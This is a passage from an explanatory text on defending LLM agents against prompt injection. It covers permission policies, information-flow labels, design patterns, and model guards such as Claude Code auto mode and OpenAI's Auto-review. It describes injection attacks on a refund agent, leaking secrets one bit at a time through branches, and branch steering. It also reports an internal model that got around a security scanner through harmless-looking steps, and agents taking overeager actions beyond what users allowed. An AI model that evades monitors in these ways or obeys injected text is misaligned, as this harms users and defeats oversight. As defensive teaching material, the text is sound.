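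In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. Since nobody refused an increase, the results mostly measure how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules, not the guarantee that permissions only shrink. With the first policy and no updates, attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. When a person with a good understanding of security reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so this reviewer had few to consider.

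How the benchmark counts attacks also affects these figures. Shi and colleagues left out two travel tasks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent isn't designed to prevent that. *AgentCap* restored them for its comparison with Progent. In another task, the benchmark's code counted a harmful call as a success even when Progent had blocked it, and the researchers corrected those results by hand. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore reports a second attack rate, which excludes attacks whose identifiable harmful calls were all denied.

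### Ten small refunds

Suppose a customer files ten tickets in one day, each for an item that cost 95 dollars. Each refund call passes every check, so the agent pays all ten. The shop has paid out 950 dollars without a clerk looking at any of the refunds, which is what the limit was meant to prevent.

The shop needs a rule that uses a running total, such as one that holds any refund that would bring a customer's total for the day above 100 dollars. This is still a safety property, and Schneider's monitors can store such totals. AgentSpec's checks receive the record of the current run, so they can add up the refunds in it, but they would miss refunds made in other runs, and ten tickets may be handled in ten separate runs. Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so the policy would have to change after every refund. The simplest place to keep the total is the payment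 database, which all runs share.

A customer with ten accounts could get around this rule too. A daily cap for the whole shop would limit the loss, but it would also delay legitimate refunds if a lorry overturned and broke a large shipment of mugs. Each version of the rule limits a number, and no such limit fully captures the shop's aim of stopping people from cheating it.

### Harm that no rule covers

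Blocking by default protects against tools and arguments nobody thought about. If someone connects a new tool for gift vouchers, the agent can't use it until a rule allows it.

But default blocking does not help when harm comes through a permitted call. The agent is allowed to email the customer who wrote the ticket, and it can write anything in that email. Suppose a ticket persuades the agent to promise a free replacement mug every year for life. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the email goes out. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not protect against harmful text or against attacks that need only the permissions the task already requires. The shop could make the agent choose from fixed email templates, but then the agent could not answer unusual questions.

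### Rules that a model writes

Writing rules by hand takes work, so both teams had language models write them. For AgentSpec, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing examples from a tenth of the risky coding cases, and its rules caught 87 percent of the remaining cases. For self-driving cars, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while rules adopted from earlier work prevented them in all eight. The household robot results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe 95.56 percent as the rules' precision in one place and as the share of risky cases stopped in another. The second description conflicts with their reported recall of 70.96 percent, since recall normally means the share of risky cases stopped.

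Code enforces a rule consistently even when the rule is wrong. The rules that failed were either too narrow or too broad. One protected only the system files named in the examples and left similar files exposed. Another, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

If a model writes the policy before the agent reads any untrusted data, an attacker cannot influence it, though the model can still make mistakes. Progent relies on this for its first policy and assumes that the user's request is honest. The shop should therefore derive the first policy from its own instruction to settle ticket 902 rather than from the ticket.

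Later updates do depend on untrusted data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver turns any loosening into a request for approval, but someone still has to refuse it. If a ticket mentions order 4417 and contains the hidden instruction about three other orders, the model may put all four in one request. A fixed rule that lists the customer's own orders would be safer, and Progent lets the shop give such a rule priority over anything the model writes.

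### One permission for everything

A rule for `issue_refund` is easy to write because the tool does one thing. A shell tool runs any command the operating system accepts, so it can delete files, send data and start other programs. The enforcement point receives only the text of the call, such as `run_shell("rm orders.csv")`.

A rule that blocks commands containing `rm`, which deletes files, leaves the agent other ways to delete them. The agent could run `find . -delete`, or it could write a short Python program to disk in one call and run it in the next. This general problem predates agents. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way of sending one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

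One of AgentSpec's rules for code agents looks for programs that fetch a page from an unapproved website and then print or save its contents. It searches the source code for signs of both, but AgentSpec acknowledges that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. An enforcement point can also miss a tool altogether. One version of Progent runs as a separate program between the agent and its outside tools, so it can't check tools built into the agent.

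The limits on a shell should therefore come from the sandbox it runs in rather than from checks on how a command is worded. If the sandbox contains only a copy of the order file and has no network connection or payment key, a deletion will do little harm however the agent phrases it. The shop could also do without a shell, since four narrow tools are enough for refunds.

### Why enforcement must lie outside the model

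The case for putting limits in code, rather than in the prompt or the model's training, can be set out as an argument:

1. The refund agent has to read text from strangers, and any text in its context can influence what the model produces.
2. Nobody can guarantee that such text will never lead the model to propose a forbidden call.
3. Prompt instructions and safety training work only by changing what the model produces.
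4. A forbidden call does harm only if software outside the model carries it out.
5. Code outside the model can refuse the call under a rule that no text in the context can change.
6. So a limit that has to hold every time must lie outside the model.

The second premise is still true, though it gets weaker as models improve. Without any added defence, Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 6.8 percent of the attacks in Progent's tests, and Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, carried out 4.8 percent. With Progent, the rates fell to 0.5 and 0.3 percent. Even a rate of 6.8 percent is a problem when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, twenty malicious tickets would have about a 76 percent chance of at least one success. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In *LEANGUARD*'s tests of small models, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 46.7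 percent with 0.8 billion parameters to 74.4 percent with 9 billion.

The fourth premise does not cover harm from words. If the agent emails a customer that a smouldering heater is safe, the email tool has worked as intended, and the harm happens when the customer believes the message.

The fifth premise is true of a fixed rule about amounts, but not of every check outside the model. *AIRGuard* (2026), which controls an agent's authority while it runs, fails mainly when it does not recognise an attack. The paper also reports at least ten attacks that succeeded even though another defence, ARGUS, had blocked part of them. The argument therefore shows that a guaranteed limit has to be outside the model, but not that putting a limit there is enough to guarantee it.

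### When strict rules get in the way

Strict rules sometimes block useful work, and critics say operators respond by loosening them. Success rates fell by about 4 points on safe tasks with AgentSpec and by about 3 points on tasks without attacks with Progent. Heavier blocking can reduce success further. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested a small language model as a gate on tool calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the gate intervened on 78 percent of calls. On office tasks, the task success rate fell from 26 to 16 percent, although no attack had succeeded there without the gate.

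*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that short Python checks on a call's arguments and the state of the database could raise task success as well as prevent rule violations. Some wrong actions change the database so that the agent can no longer complete the task, so blocking them keeps a correct result possible.

*SecureClaw* (2026) compared agents that could recover after a blocked call with agents that couldn't. Recovery raised task success by 16.0 points on Agent Security Bench and by 26.7 points on a second set of tasks, without letting more attacks succeed. On the second set, recovery added about one tool call for every three tasks. *SecureClaw*'s distributed policy checks took roughly 150 to 170 milliseconds, much longer than AgentSpec's but less than the half second to two seconds the paper allows for a model call.

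The evidence that operators loosen rules is more general. *Protection of Information*, a summary of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, warns that users will find a way around protection that is too inconvenient. That is a sensible expectation, but it is not based on measurements of what companies do with their agents. Progent's tests simulated a careless operator who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. Attacks still rarely succeeded, even when the attackers' text asked for wider permissions. A tired operator could also switch the checks off, which the tests did not cover.

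The reply is a reason to write better rules, but it doesn't show that the model can enforce them instead. Suppose clerks at the shop receive fifty held refunds a day, nearly all for a lamp that costs 104 dollars, and raise the limit to 10,000 dollars to stop the holds. The enforcement point would still work as designed, but it would hardly protect the shop. A limit of 110 dollars would have let the lamp refunds through while still holding larger ones.

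## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A refund limit restricts what the agent may do, regardless of why it proposed the call. Text in a ticket could still lead the agent to refund a lamp that never broke, or to promise the ticket's author a free mug every year, without any call breaking the rules. The shop can also limit how much untrusted text influences the agent's choices.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with harmful side effects on the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers the agent's output. A reply to a customer, for example, should not contain a link that carries private data to an attacker, or text that could mislead another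 agent later.

### Why the principle is so strict

The earlier argument for enforcing limits outside the model covered calls that a rule forbids. It also extends to calls that the rules allow, because a permitted refund or email can do harm if a hostile ticket prompted it. The system therefore has to prevent untrusted text from triggering consequential actions, instead of relying on the model to ignore the text.

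The argument assumes that safety training, careful prompts and screening by other models cannot guarantee that an attack will fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call defences that rely on models heuristic, because they may work well in practice but come with no proof. They compare the problem to computer vision, where over a decade of research on images altered to fool a model has produced no solution. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, notes that attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. A low attack rate on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who has studied it, though none of this proves that a model can't be made reliable.

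The conclusion is stronger than some shops need. A low attack rate may be enough for a shop if the worst outcome is an occasional wrong refund of 38 dollars.

Read literally, the principle would also rule out a refund agent, because a ticket has to be able to trigger a refund. The shop must therefore decide what a ticket may influence. It could let the ticket determine whether a refund is due, but not which customer's order the agent refunds or how much it pays. Designers can make that decision only if they know the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend building agents for one application, and doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

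### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build such agents.

In the **action selector**, the model turns a plain-English request into an action from a fixed list and never gets the action's results back.

In **plan-then-execute**, described earlier, a planner writes all the steps first. This protects against injection only if the planner finishes before the agent reads any untrusted text. Later steps can then use the results of earlier ones, but those results cannot add new steps.

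The **dual LLM** pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a variable such as `$REPLY`, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. Ordinary code inserts the contents when the tool runs.

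**Map-reduce** is a special case of the dual LLM pattern, used for large numbers of documents. A separate quarantined model reads each document and answers in a restricted format, such as yes or no. Code or another model then combines the answers.

In **code-then-execute**, the model writes a program instead of a list of steps. The program can call tools and pass untrusted text to models that have no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite a 2025 framework by Debenedetti and colleagues as an example.

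**Context minimisation** deletes text from the context once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to give a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and removes the customer's message before the model writes its answer.

Each pattern would leave the refund agent with different abilities:

| Pattern | What the agent could still do | What a hostile ticket could still change | What the shop would lose |
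|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Choose between "refund the reported item", "send the tracking link" and "pass to a clerk" | Which of these the agent chooses | Requests that are not on the list, and decisions that depend on a lookup |
| Plan-then-execute | Look up the order, refund it and write to the customer | Values that pass between steps, such as the text of the email | Tickets where the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as the two swapped parcels |
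| Dual LLM | Have a ticket summarised and send the summary to a clerk | What the summary says | Plans that respond to details in the ticket |
| Map-reduce | Ask whether each heater ticket reports a fire, and count the answers | The answer for that one ticket | Connections between tickets that nobody thought to ask about |
| Code-then-execute | Work through several orders in one ticket, with a rule for each kind of complaint | Values in the program, and which branch runs if a condition depends on them | Cases the program does not provide for |
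| Context minimisation | Turn the ticket into an order lookup, then write a reply from the order alone | Which lookup the agent makes | Replies that respond to what the customer wrote |

For a furniture retailer's support chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation patterns. They also want the customer's login to determine whose orders the chatbot can reach, as in the shop's permission rule. They recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to cover every threat. They judged each pattern's drawbacks from ten case studies and did not measure how many tasks an agent completes under each.

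### A fixed plan and a free email

A fixed plan protects the choice of tools much better than it protects the data passed to them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but they can change anything in the body of the email.

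The refund plan for ticket 902 avoided this problem by using a fixed sentence for the email. Suppose the shop wants friendlier replies and changes the plan:

```
E1  read_ticket(902)
E2  get_order(4417)
E3  issue_refund(order=4417, amount=E2.price)
E4  write a friendly reply, using E1.text and E2      (a model call)
E5  send_email(to=E2.customer, text=E4)
```

Whatever the ticket contains, the agent will make one refund and send one email to the customer on the order. But the model call in `E4` reads the ticket, so a hostile ticket can influence every word of the reply. The reply could promise the free mugs or, if the order record includes a clerk's private note, quote that note. A clerk who approved the plan could not have foreseen either, because the reply had not been written yet.

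The same gap is more serious with broader tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits in advance to running two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Injected text could still make the assistant find a sensitive file and move it to a public network drive.

The shop could close the gap by going back to fixed sentences, or narrow it by removing the ticket and the clerk's note from what `E4` reads. The reply would then be polite but general, and it couldn't mention that the mug was a birthday present.

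### Labels that follow the data

Removing untrusted text by hand is tedious, and designers will miss some. Information-flow control automates the tracking by labeling data and passing the labels on to whatever the system computes from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a system from Microsoft.

Each piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, code works out the labels of the result:

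```
trusted    with trusted      gives   trusted
trusted    with untrusted    gives   untrusted
readers A  with readers B    gives   the people in both A and B
```

Suppose the clerks and the customer may read order 4417, but only the clerks may read the private note. A text that draws on both the order and the note gets a label that allows only the clerks to read it.

The harness compares these labels with a policy before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

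- A consequential call may run only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out may run only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S the set of people who may read the data.

The second rule limits the damage from prompt injection by keeping data from people who shouldn't have it. Alone, it would not stop prompt injection, since a hostile ticket could still cause a refund.

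Nobody can reliably trace which words in the context led a model to propose a call, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in its context. In a plain loop, the refund agent's context would contain untrusted text as soon as `read_ticket` returned, and the harness would block every refund after that, including the legitimate one for the mug.

FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted results from the planner. Suppose the harness has already confirmed that the author of ticket 902 placed order 4417. The run could then go as follows:

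| Step | What enters the planner's context | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| The shop asks it to settle ticket 902 on order 4417 | The instruction | Trusted |
| `get_order(4417)` | One mug, 38 dollars, no refund so far | Trusted |
| `read_ticket(902)` | Only a variable name, `#ticket` | Trusted |
| A quarantined model checks whether `#ticket` reports damage | Only a variable name, `#answer` | Trusted |
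| The planner opens `#answer` | "Yes" | Untrusted, but limited to a yes or no |
| `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=38)` | "Paid", if the shop's policy accepts an untrusted yes or no | Unchanged |

The fifth step uses a third kind of label, which records how much information a value can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction such as refunding three other orders. A choice from a short list carries slightly more, and free text has no limit. The shop can therefore allow a refund based on an untrusted yes or no and still block one based on free text. This doesn't stop a customer from lying about the damage, which she could also do with a human clerk.

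The rules can also treat the parts of a call differently. For `send_email`, the shop could require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message. That makes friendly replies possible again, but it also lets untrusted text influence what the email says.

### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated environments. The table shows results with GPT-4o. The task columns give the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when there were no attacks, and the average weights the four environments equally.

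| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Plain loop, label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Hidden variables without a quarantined model, label checks | 0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

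The paper's headline claim is that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner, meaning the plain loop under the same checks. Its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of the unprotected loop. The gap was smaller when attacks were planted in the data, with FIDES completing 50 percent of tasks and the unprotected loop 72 percent, because the attacks also distracted the unprotected agent from its tasks.

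Even with the checks switched off, hiding untrusted text stopped most attacks; 21 succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against the plain loop. Those 21 succeeded because the planner could still open an untrusted variable and continue. The version without a quarantined model allowed no attacks with the checks off, because its planner could not open the variables.

With the checks on, FIDES also completed more tasks than the plain loop in every environment except travel. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data gets out. The plain loop could use them directly, while GPT-4o had trouble using FIDES's variables.

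Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, reduced some of FIDES's performance loss. Its lead over the plain loop with checks on grew from 8 to 16 points, and its success on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent. With the checks off, it was only 6.3 points behind the plain loop, so most of the difficulty with using variables had disappeared.

Other failures will remain no matter how good the model is. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy checks block the payment, as they are designed to. In more than 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, the agent must choose its next action from data it has just read.

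The table's zeros for FIDES with checks exclude three attacks that the benchmark's own scoring recorded as successful. The researchers reviewed these by hand and excluded them on the grounds that the checks had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had only altered some text. Under the last criterion, an email promising free mugs would not count as an attack.

The labels were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. A shop has to label its own fields without knowing where an attack will come from, and text in a field it wrongly trusts gets past every check. The tested version also did not enforce yes-or-no answers, because the researchers found them unnecessary for most of the tasks, so the results don't show how well the one-bit refund decision would work.

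### One bit through a branch

Labels follow a value as it moves from one variable to another. Information can also escape through a decision that depends on the value, which is called an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not prevent implicit flows. They argue that preventing them would essentially mean blocking every call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything secret.

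Dongol defines relative security by comparing an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same text, the secrets differ, and the attacker observes something different. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever it leaks the difference between two secrets, the reference agent also leaks it for some text the attacker could have sent.

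The comparison allows for disclosures the user wants. Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction that obtains the calendar gives the attacker nothing new, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too. If the assistant can also read a password reset code and an injected instruction obtains that code, the assistant fails the test, because the reference agent never sends the code to anyone.

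In Dongol's example of an implicit flow, a quarantined model reads the user's private notes together with an attacker's email, and the plan sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the model's answer. The label check passes either way because both numbers are public constants. But injected text can make the answer depend on whether the notes contain a particular value, which the attacker then learns from the number.

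The shop could make the same mistake with two harmless emails:

```
urgent = quarantined_model(ticket, clerk_note, "Is this urgent? yes/no")

if urgent == yes:   send_email(customer, "We will reply today.")
else:               send_email(customer, "We will reply within three days.")
```

The model's answer should depend only on the ticket. But a hostile ticket could get the model to answer "yes" exactly when the clerk's note records a suspicion of fraud. The customer could then tell from the wording of the email whether the shop suspects her. Neither possible email contains anything private, so a check on the text's labels would miss the leak.

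A single bit reveals little, but an attacker can collect many. If each ticket answers one yes-or-no question about a secret four-digit number, fourteen tickets are enough to identify it, because 2^14 is greater than 10,000.

Dongol's other versions of this agent show that the problem is hard to fix with labels alone. If the plan sends the model's reply as free text and there are no labels, the model can quote the notes. If labels mark every reply based on the notes as private, nothing leaks, but the check also refuses the honest reply. For the shop, it is easier to keep the clerk's note away from the model that reads the ticket, so that the model's answer can't depend on the note.

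### Taking the tools away

Dongol also proves a general guarantee for a simpler defence called the fence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. Every plan is then relatively secure, whatever text the model treats as an instruction. The proof assumes that each injected instruction leads to a single call and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on the secrets. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified them all.

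A fence would make the refund agent useless, because the agent has to read the ticket before issuing a refund, and reading it would remove access to both `issue_refund` and `send_email`. Dongol's definition does not capture this loss because the reference agent loses the same tools, so the shop still has to count how many tickets the agent settles.

An agent that works through a queue has to get its tools back at some point. If the shop restores them for ticket 903 while the text of ticket 902 is still in the context, an instruction in the old ticket can take effect. The shop therefore has to start each ticket with an empty context and also treat any memory that carries text from earlier tickets as untrusted.

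The guarantee covers only leaks of secrets, so the shop still needs its permission rule for harmful actions that reveal nothing to the attacker, such as the three fraudulent refunds. The guarantee also requires a plan made before the agent reads untrusted text. An agent in a ReAct loop has no such plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

### Agents that work through a screen

Isolation is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks at the screen again before every action, and that screen may show a stranger's message next to a program's own buttons.

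*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) nevertheless has a planner write the whole plan before the agent sees anything untrusted, with branches for situations the planner expects, such as a login page or an error message. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, frontier models kept at most 57 percent of their performance under this design, so a model that normally completes 70 tasks in 100 would complete at most about 40. Smaller open-weight models improved by up to 19 percent, much as a small model did better on the map tasks when it had to plan first.

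In return, injected instructions can't add steps to the plan, but an attacker can still choose among the steps already in it. Misleading content on the screen can make the agent misjudge its situation and follow the wrong branch, for instance to a malicious website. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering and concludes that upfront planning needs additional defences against it. The wrong branch here can lead to actions, whereas the branch in the shop's two-email example gave away one bit of information.

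*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent whose planner sees the screen with the untrusted parts covered. Trusting the whole screen would be unsafe, and trusting none of it would make the agent useless. The planner can send questions to a quarantined model that sees everything. The answer must fit a type the planner specified, and it comes back as a hidden variable. Files also have trust labels, so a file from the internet counts as untrusted.

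The reader in *Secure-CUA* (2026) gets even less information. It receives one question and the relevant part of the screen, but not the user's task, and returns a single typed value. The planner can write a separate branch for each possible answer, so whoever wrote that part of the screen can still influence which branch runs. If the refund agent worked this way, a false report of damage could still trigger a refund, but only the refund the planner had already written into that branch.

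## Guardrails that are themselves models

The shop's permission rules can't stop the refund agent from promising a customer free mugs for life. Blocking emails that contain the word "free" would also hold up offers of a free return label, and the agent could make the same promise in other words. A clerk can easily apply limits such as "promise nothing the shop hasn't agreed to" or "do nothing the customer did not ask for", but nobody can write them as conditions on a call's arguments. Designers therefore give such limits to a second model, which reads the proposed action and decides whether it stays within them.

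A guard checks whether the agent is allowed to carry out a plan, whereas the critics described earlier check whether the plan is correct. A plan to refund three strangers' orders could be free of errors and still not be allowed.

### What each kind of guard reads

Model guards differ in how much of a run they read and in what they decide.

| Kind | What it reads | What it decides | Example at the shop |
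|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output classifier | One piece of text, such as a ticket or a draft reply | Whether the text belongs to a forbidden category | Flags a ticket that contains instructions to the agent |
| Action judge | A proposed call and some of what came before it | Whether this call may run | Blocks the email about free mugs |
| Sequence monitor | The whole run so far | Whether the steps together lead to something nobody approved | Pauses a run in which the agent asked a customer if her lamp was broken too, then refunded it |

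Asking a customer a question and refunding a broken lamp are both ordinary steps, but the sequence is suspicious because the agent prompted the complaint that led to the refund.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as models that classify a prompt or a response, and AgentDoG as one trained to assess whole runs. Some toolkits combine several guards. According to *guardscope*, LlamaFirewall has a detector for attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. GuardAgent turns a safety request into code that checks the agent's actions, and ShieldAgent extracts verifiable rules from policy documents. Both use a model to write the check, so the check can contain the model's mistakes.

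Classifiers made for conversations do poorly on agents. *ASEval* (2026) tested two of them on agents' runs, turn by turn. Qwen3Guard flagged between 3.3 and 17.8 percent of harmful runs and between 2.7 and 5.2 percent of harmless conversations, so at the low end it flagged both about equally often. Llama Guard 3 raised few false alarms but detected at most 5.6 percent of harmful runs. This is probably because a harmful tool call needn't contain objectionable text. For example, `issue_refund(order=3980, amount=60)` is harmful only because another customer placed that order.

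Guards also do much better on easy cases. *OSGuard* (2026) tested guards for agents that operate a computer, using a score that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A Gemini model scored 1 on ordinary actions, but no model scored above 0.48 on actions from runs with added risks.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an action judge that makes most of these decisions instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

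Read-only actions, such as searching files, run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project. Other actions, including shell commands, go to the judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its results. The judge is first instructed to answer only yes or no and to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it evaluates the same input again with written reasoning. A separate classifier scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds any.

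The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the judge to approve an action it would otherwise block, and removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives through them. When both were left in, the judge was worse at catching overeager actions, which are meant to help but go beyond what the user allowed. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

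This design would suit the refund agent less well. The judge would receive "Settle ticket 902" and `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=38)`, but not the ticket. Text in the ticket therefore couldn't mislead the judge, but the judge also couldn't check whether the customer had complained about that order.

These are the published error rates:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
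|---|---|---|---|
| Fast yes-or-no filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17 percent is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

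Error rates depend heavily on the requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, with clear goals but unclear targets or risks. The system missed 81.0 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. About 37 percent of all state-changing actions were edits inside the project, which never reached the judge. Anderson's second requirement, that the system always invoke the check, is meant to close this gap. The judge still missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised actions that did reach it, and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, since everyday requests are rarely so unclear, but they suggest that the judge is weakest when the user's wishes are vague.

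Anthropic has since improved the judge, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent on synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted into real coding sessions. This fits the earlier finding that a checker helps most when it has information the agent lacks or has overlooked. In a separate study, the judge blocked 89 percent of 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than paid testers did when they had to approve or reject the same commands.

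### OpenAI's judge and its sequence monitor

Codex normally works in a sandbox. When it needs to do something outside, such as reach a website, a separate model, instead of the user, can decide whether to allow it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this model denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3 percent of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection, and 90.2 percent across all the kinds they tested. They add that many of the misses were too minor to matter.

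The false-alarm rate is harder to establish. The judge denied 0.9 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved, but those denials are false alarms only if the users were right to approve.

Both companies' judges evaluate one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around a security scanner through steps that each looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI then added a monitor that checks the entire run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user set. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.

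OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model could reach on a machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so its low rating may be partly due to luck. We can't yet compare the monitor with a judge of single actions, because OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates and a replayed model doesn't always misbehave in the same way.

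A low rate of successful attacks may also come from the agent's own model rather than its guard. The company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time without restrictions and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. With recent Claude models, they succeeded on average 0.09 percent of the time without auto mode and never with it, so the guard had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. The comparison between the companies is less reliable, because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review afterwards.

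### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Its guard detects 90 percent of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones:

```
harmful:       10 × 0.90  =    9 caught, 1 missed
harmless:   9,990 × 0.01  ≈  100 flagged
correct alarms: 9 out of about 109, or 8 percent
```

The guard classifies 99 percent of actions correctly, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are false because the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful, is low. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms would be correct.

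The base rate also explains why guardrails can look better in tests than in use. Most of AgentSpec's flags on risky code were right, but every instruction in that test asked for risky code.

A guard with auto mode's published rates would catch about 8 of the 10 harmful actions and flag 40 harmless ones, so 17 percent of the actions it flagged would be harmful. The fast filter alone would catch about 9 but would also flag about 850 harmless actions. These figures combine rates from different sets of actions, so they are only rough estimates.

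Reviewing fewer actions can help even more than using a better guard. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox and only the other 720 went to the judge. If all 10 harmful actions were among those 720, the guard with 1 percent false alarms would flag about 7 harmless actions instead of 100, and more than half of the actions it flagged would be harmful. This works only if the sandbox prevents harm, because the judge never reviews what happens inside it.

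OpenAI's judge denied 7 of the 720 actions. A guard with a 1 percent false alarm rate would deny about 7 even if all 720 were harmless, so we can't infer from the count how many of the denials were correct. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard in commercial service, points out that block rates aren't error rates. To measure errors, someone has to label a sample of actions independently.

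False alarms also add up over a task. If each harmless action has an independent 1 percent chance of triggering a false alarm, a run of 100 has a 63 percent chance of at least one. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that its guard flagged 18 percent of harmless calls but interrupted or questioned 37 percent of harmless tasks.

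How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. In auto mode, the agent gets the reason for the denial and tries another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to step in. If every alarm went to a clerk instead, the clerk would have to read about 109 alarms to find 9 harmful actions.

### When two guards miss the same action

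Designers often add a second guard to catch what the first one misses. The chance that an action gets past both is:

```
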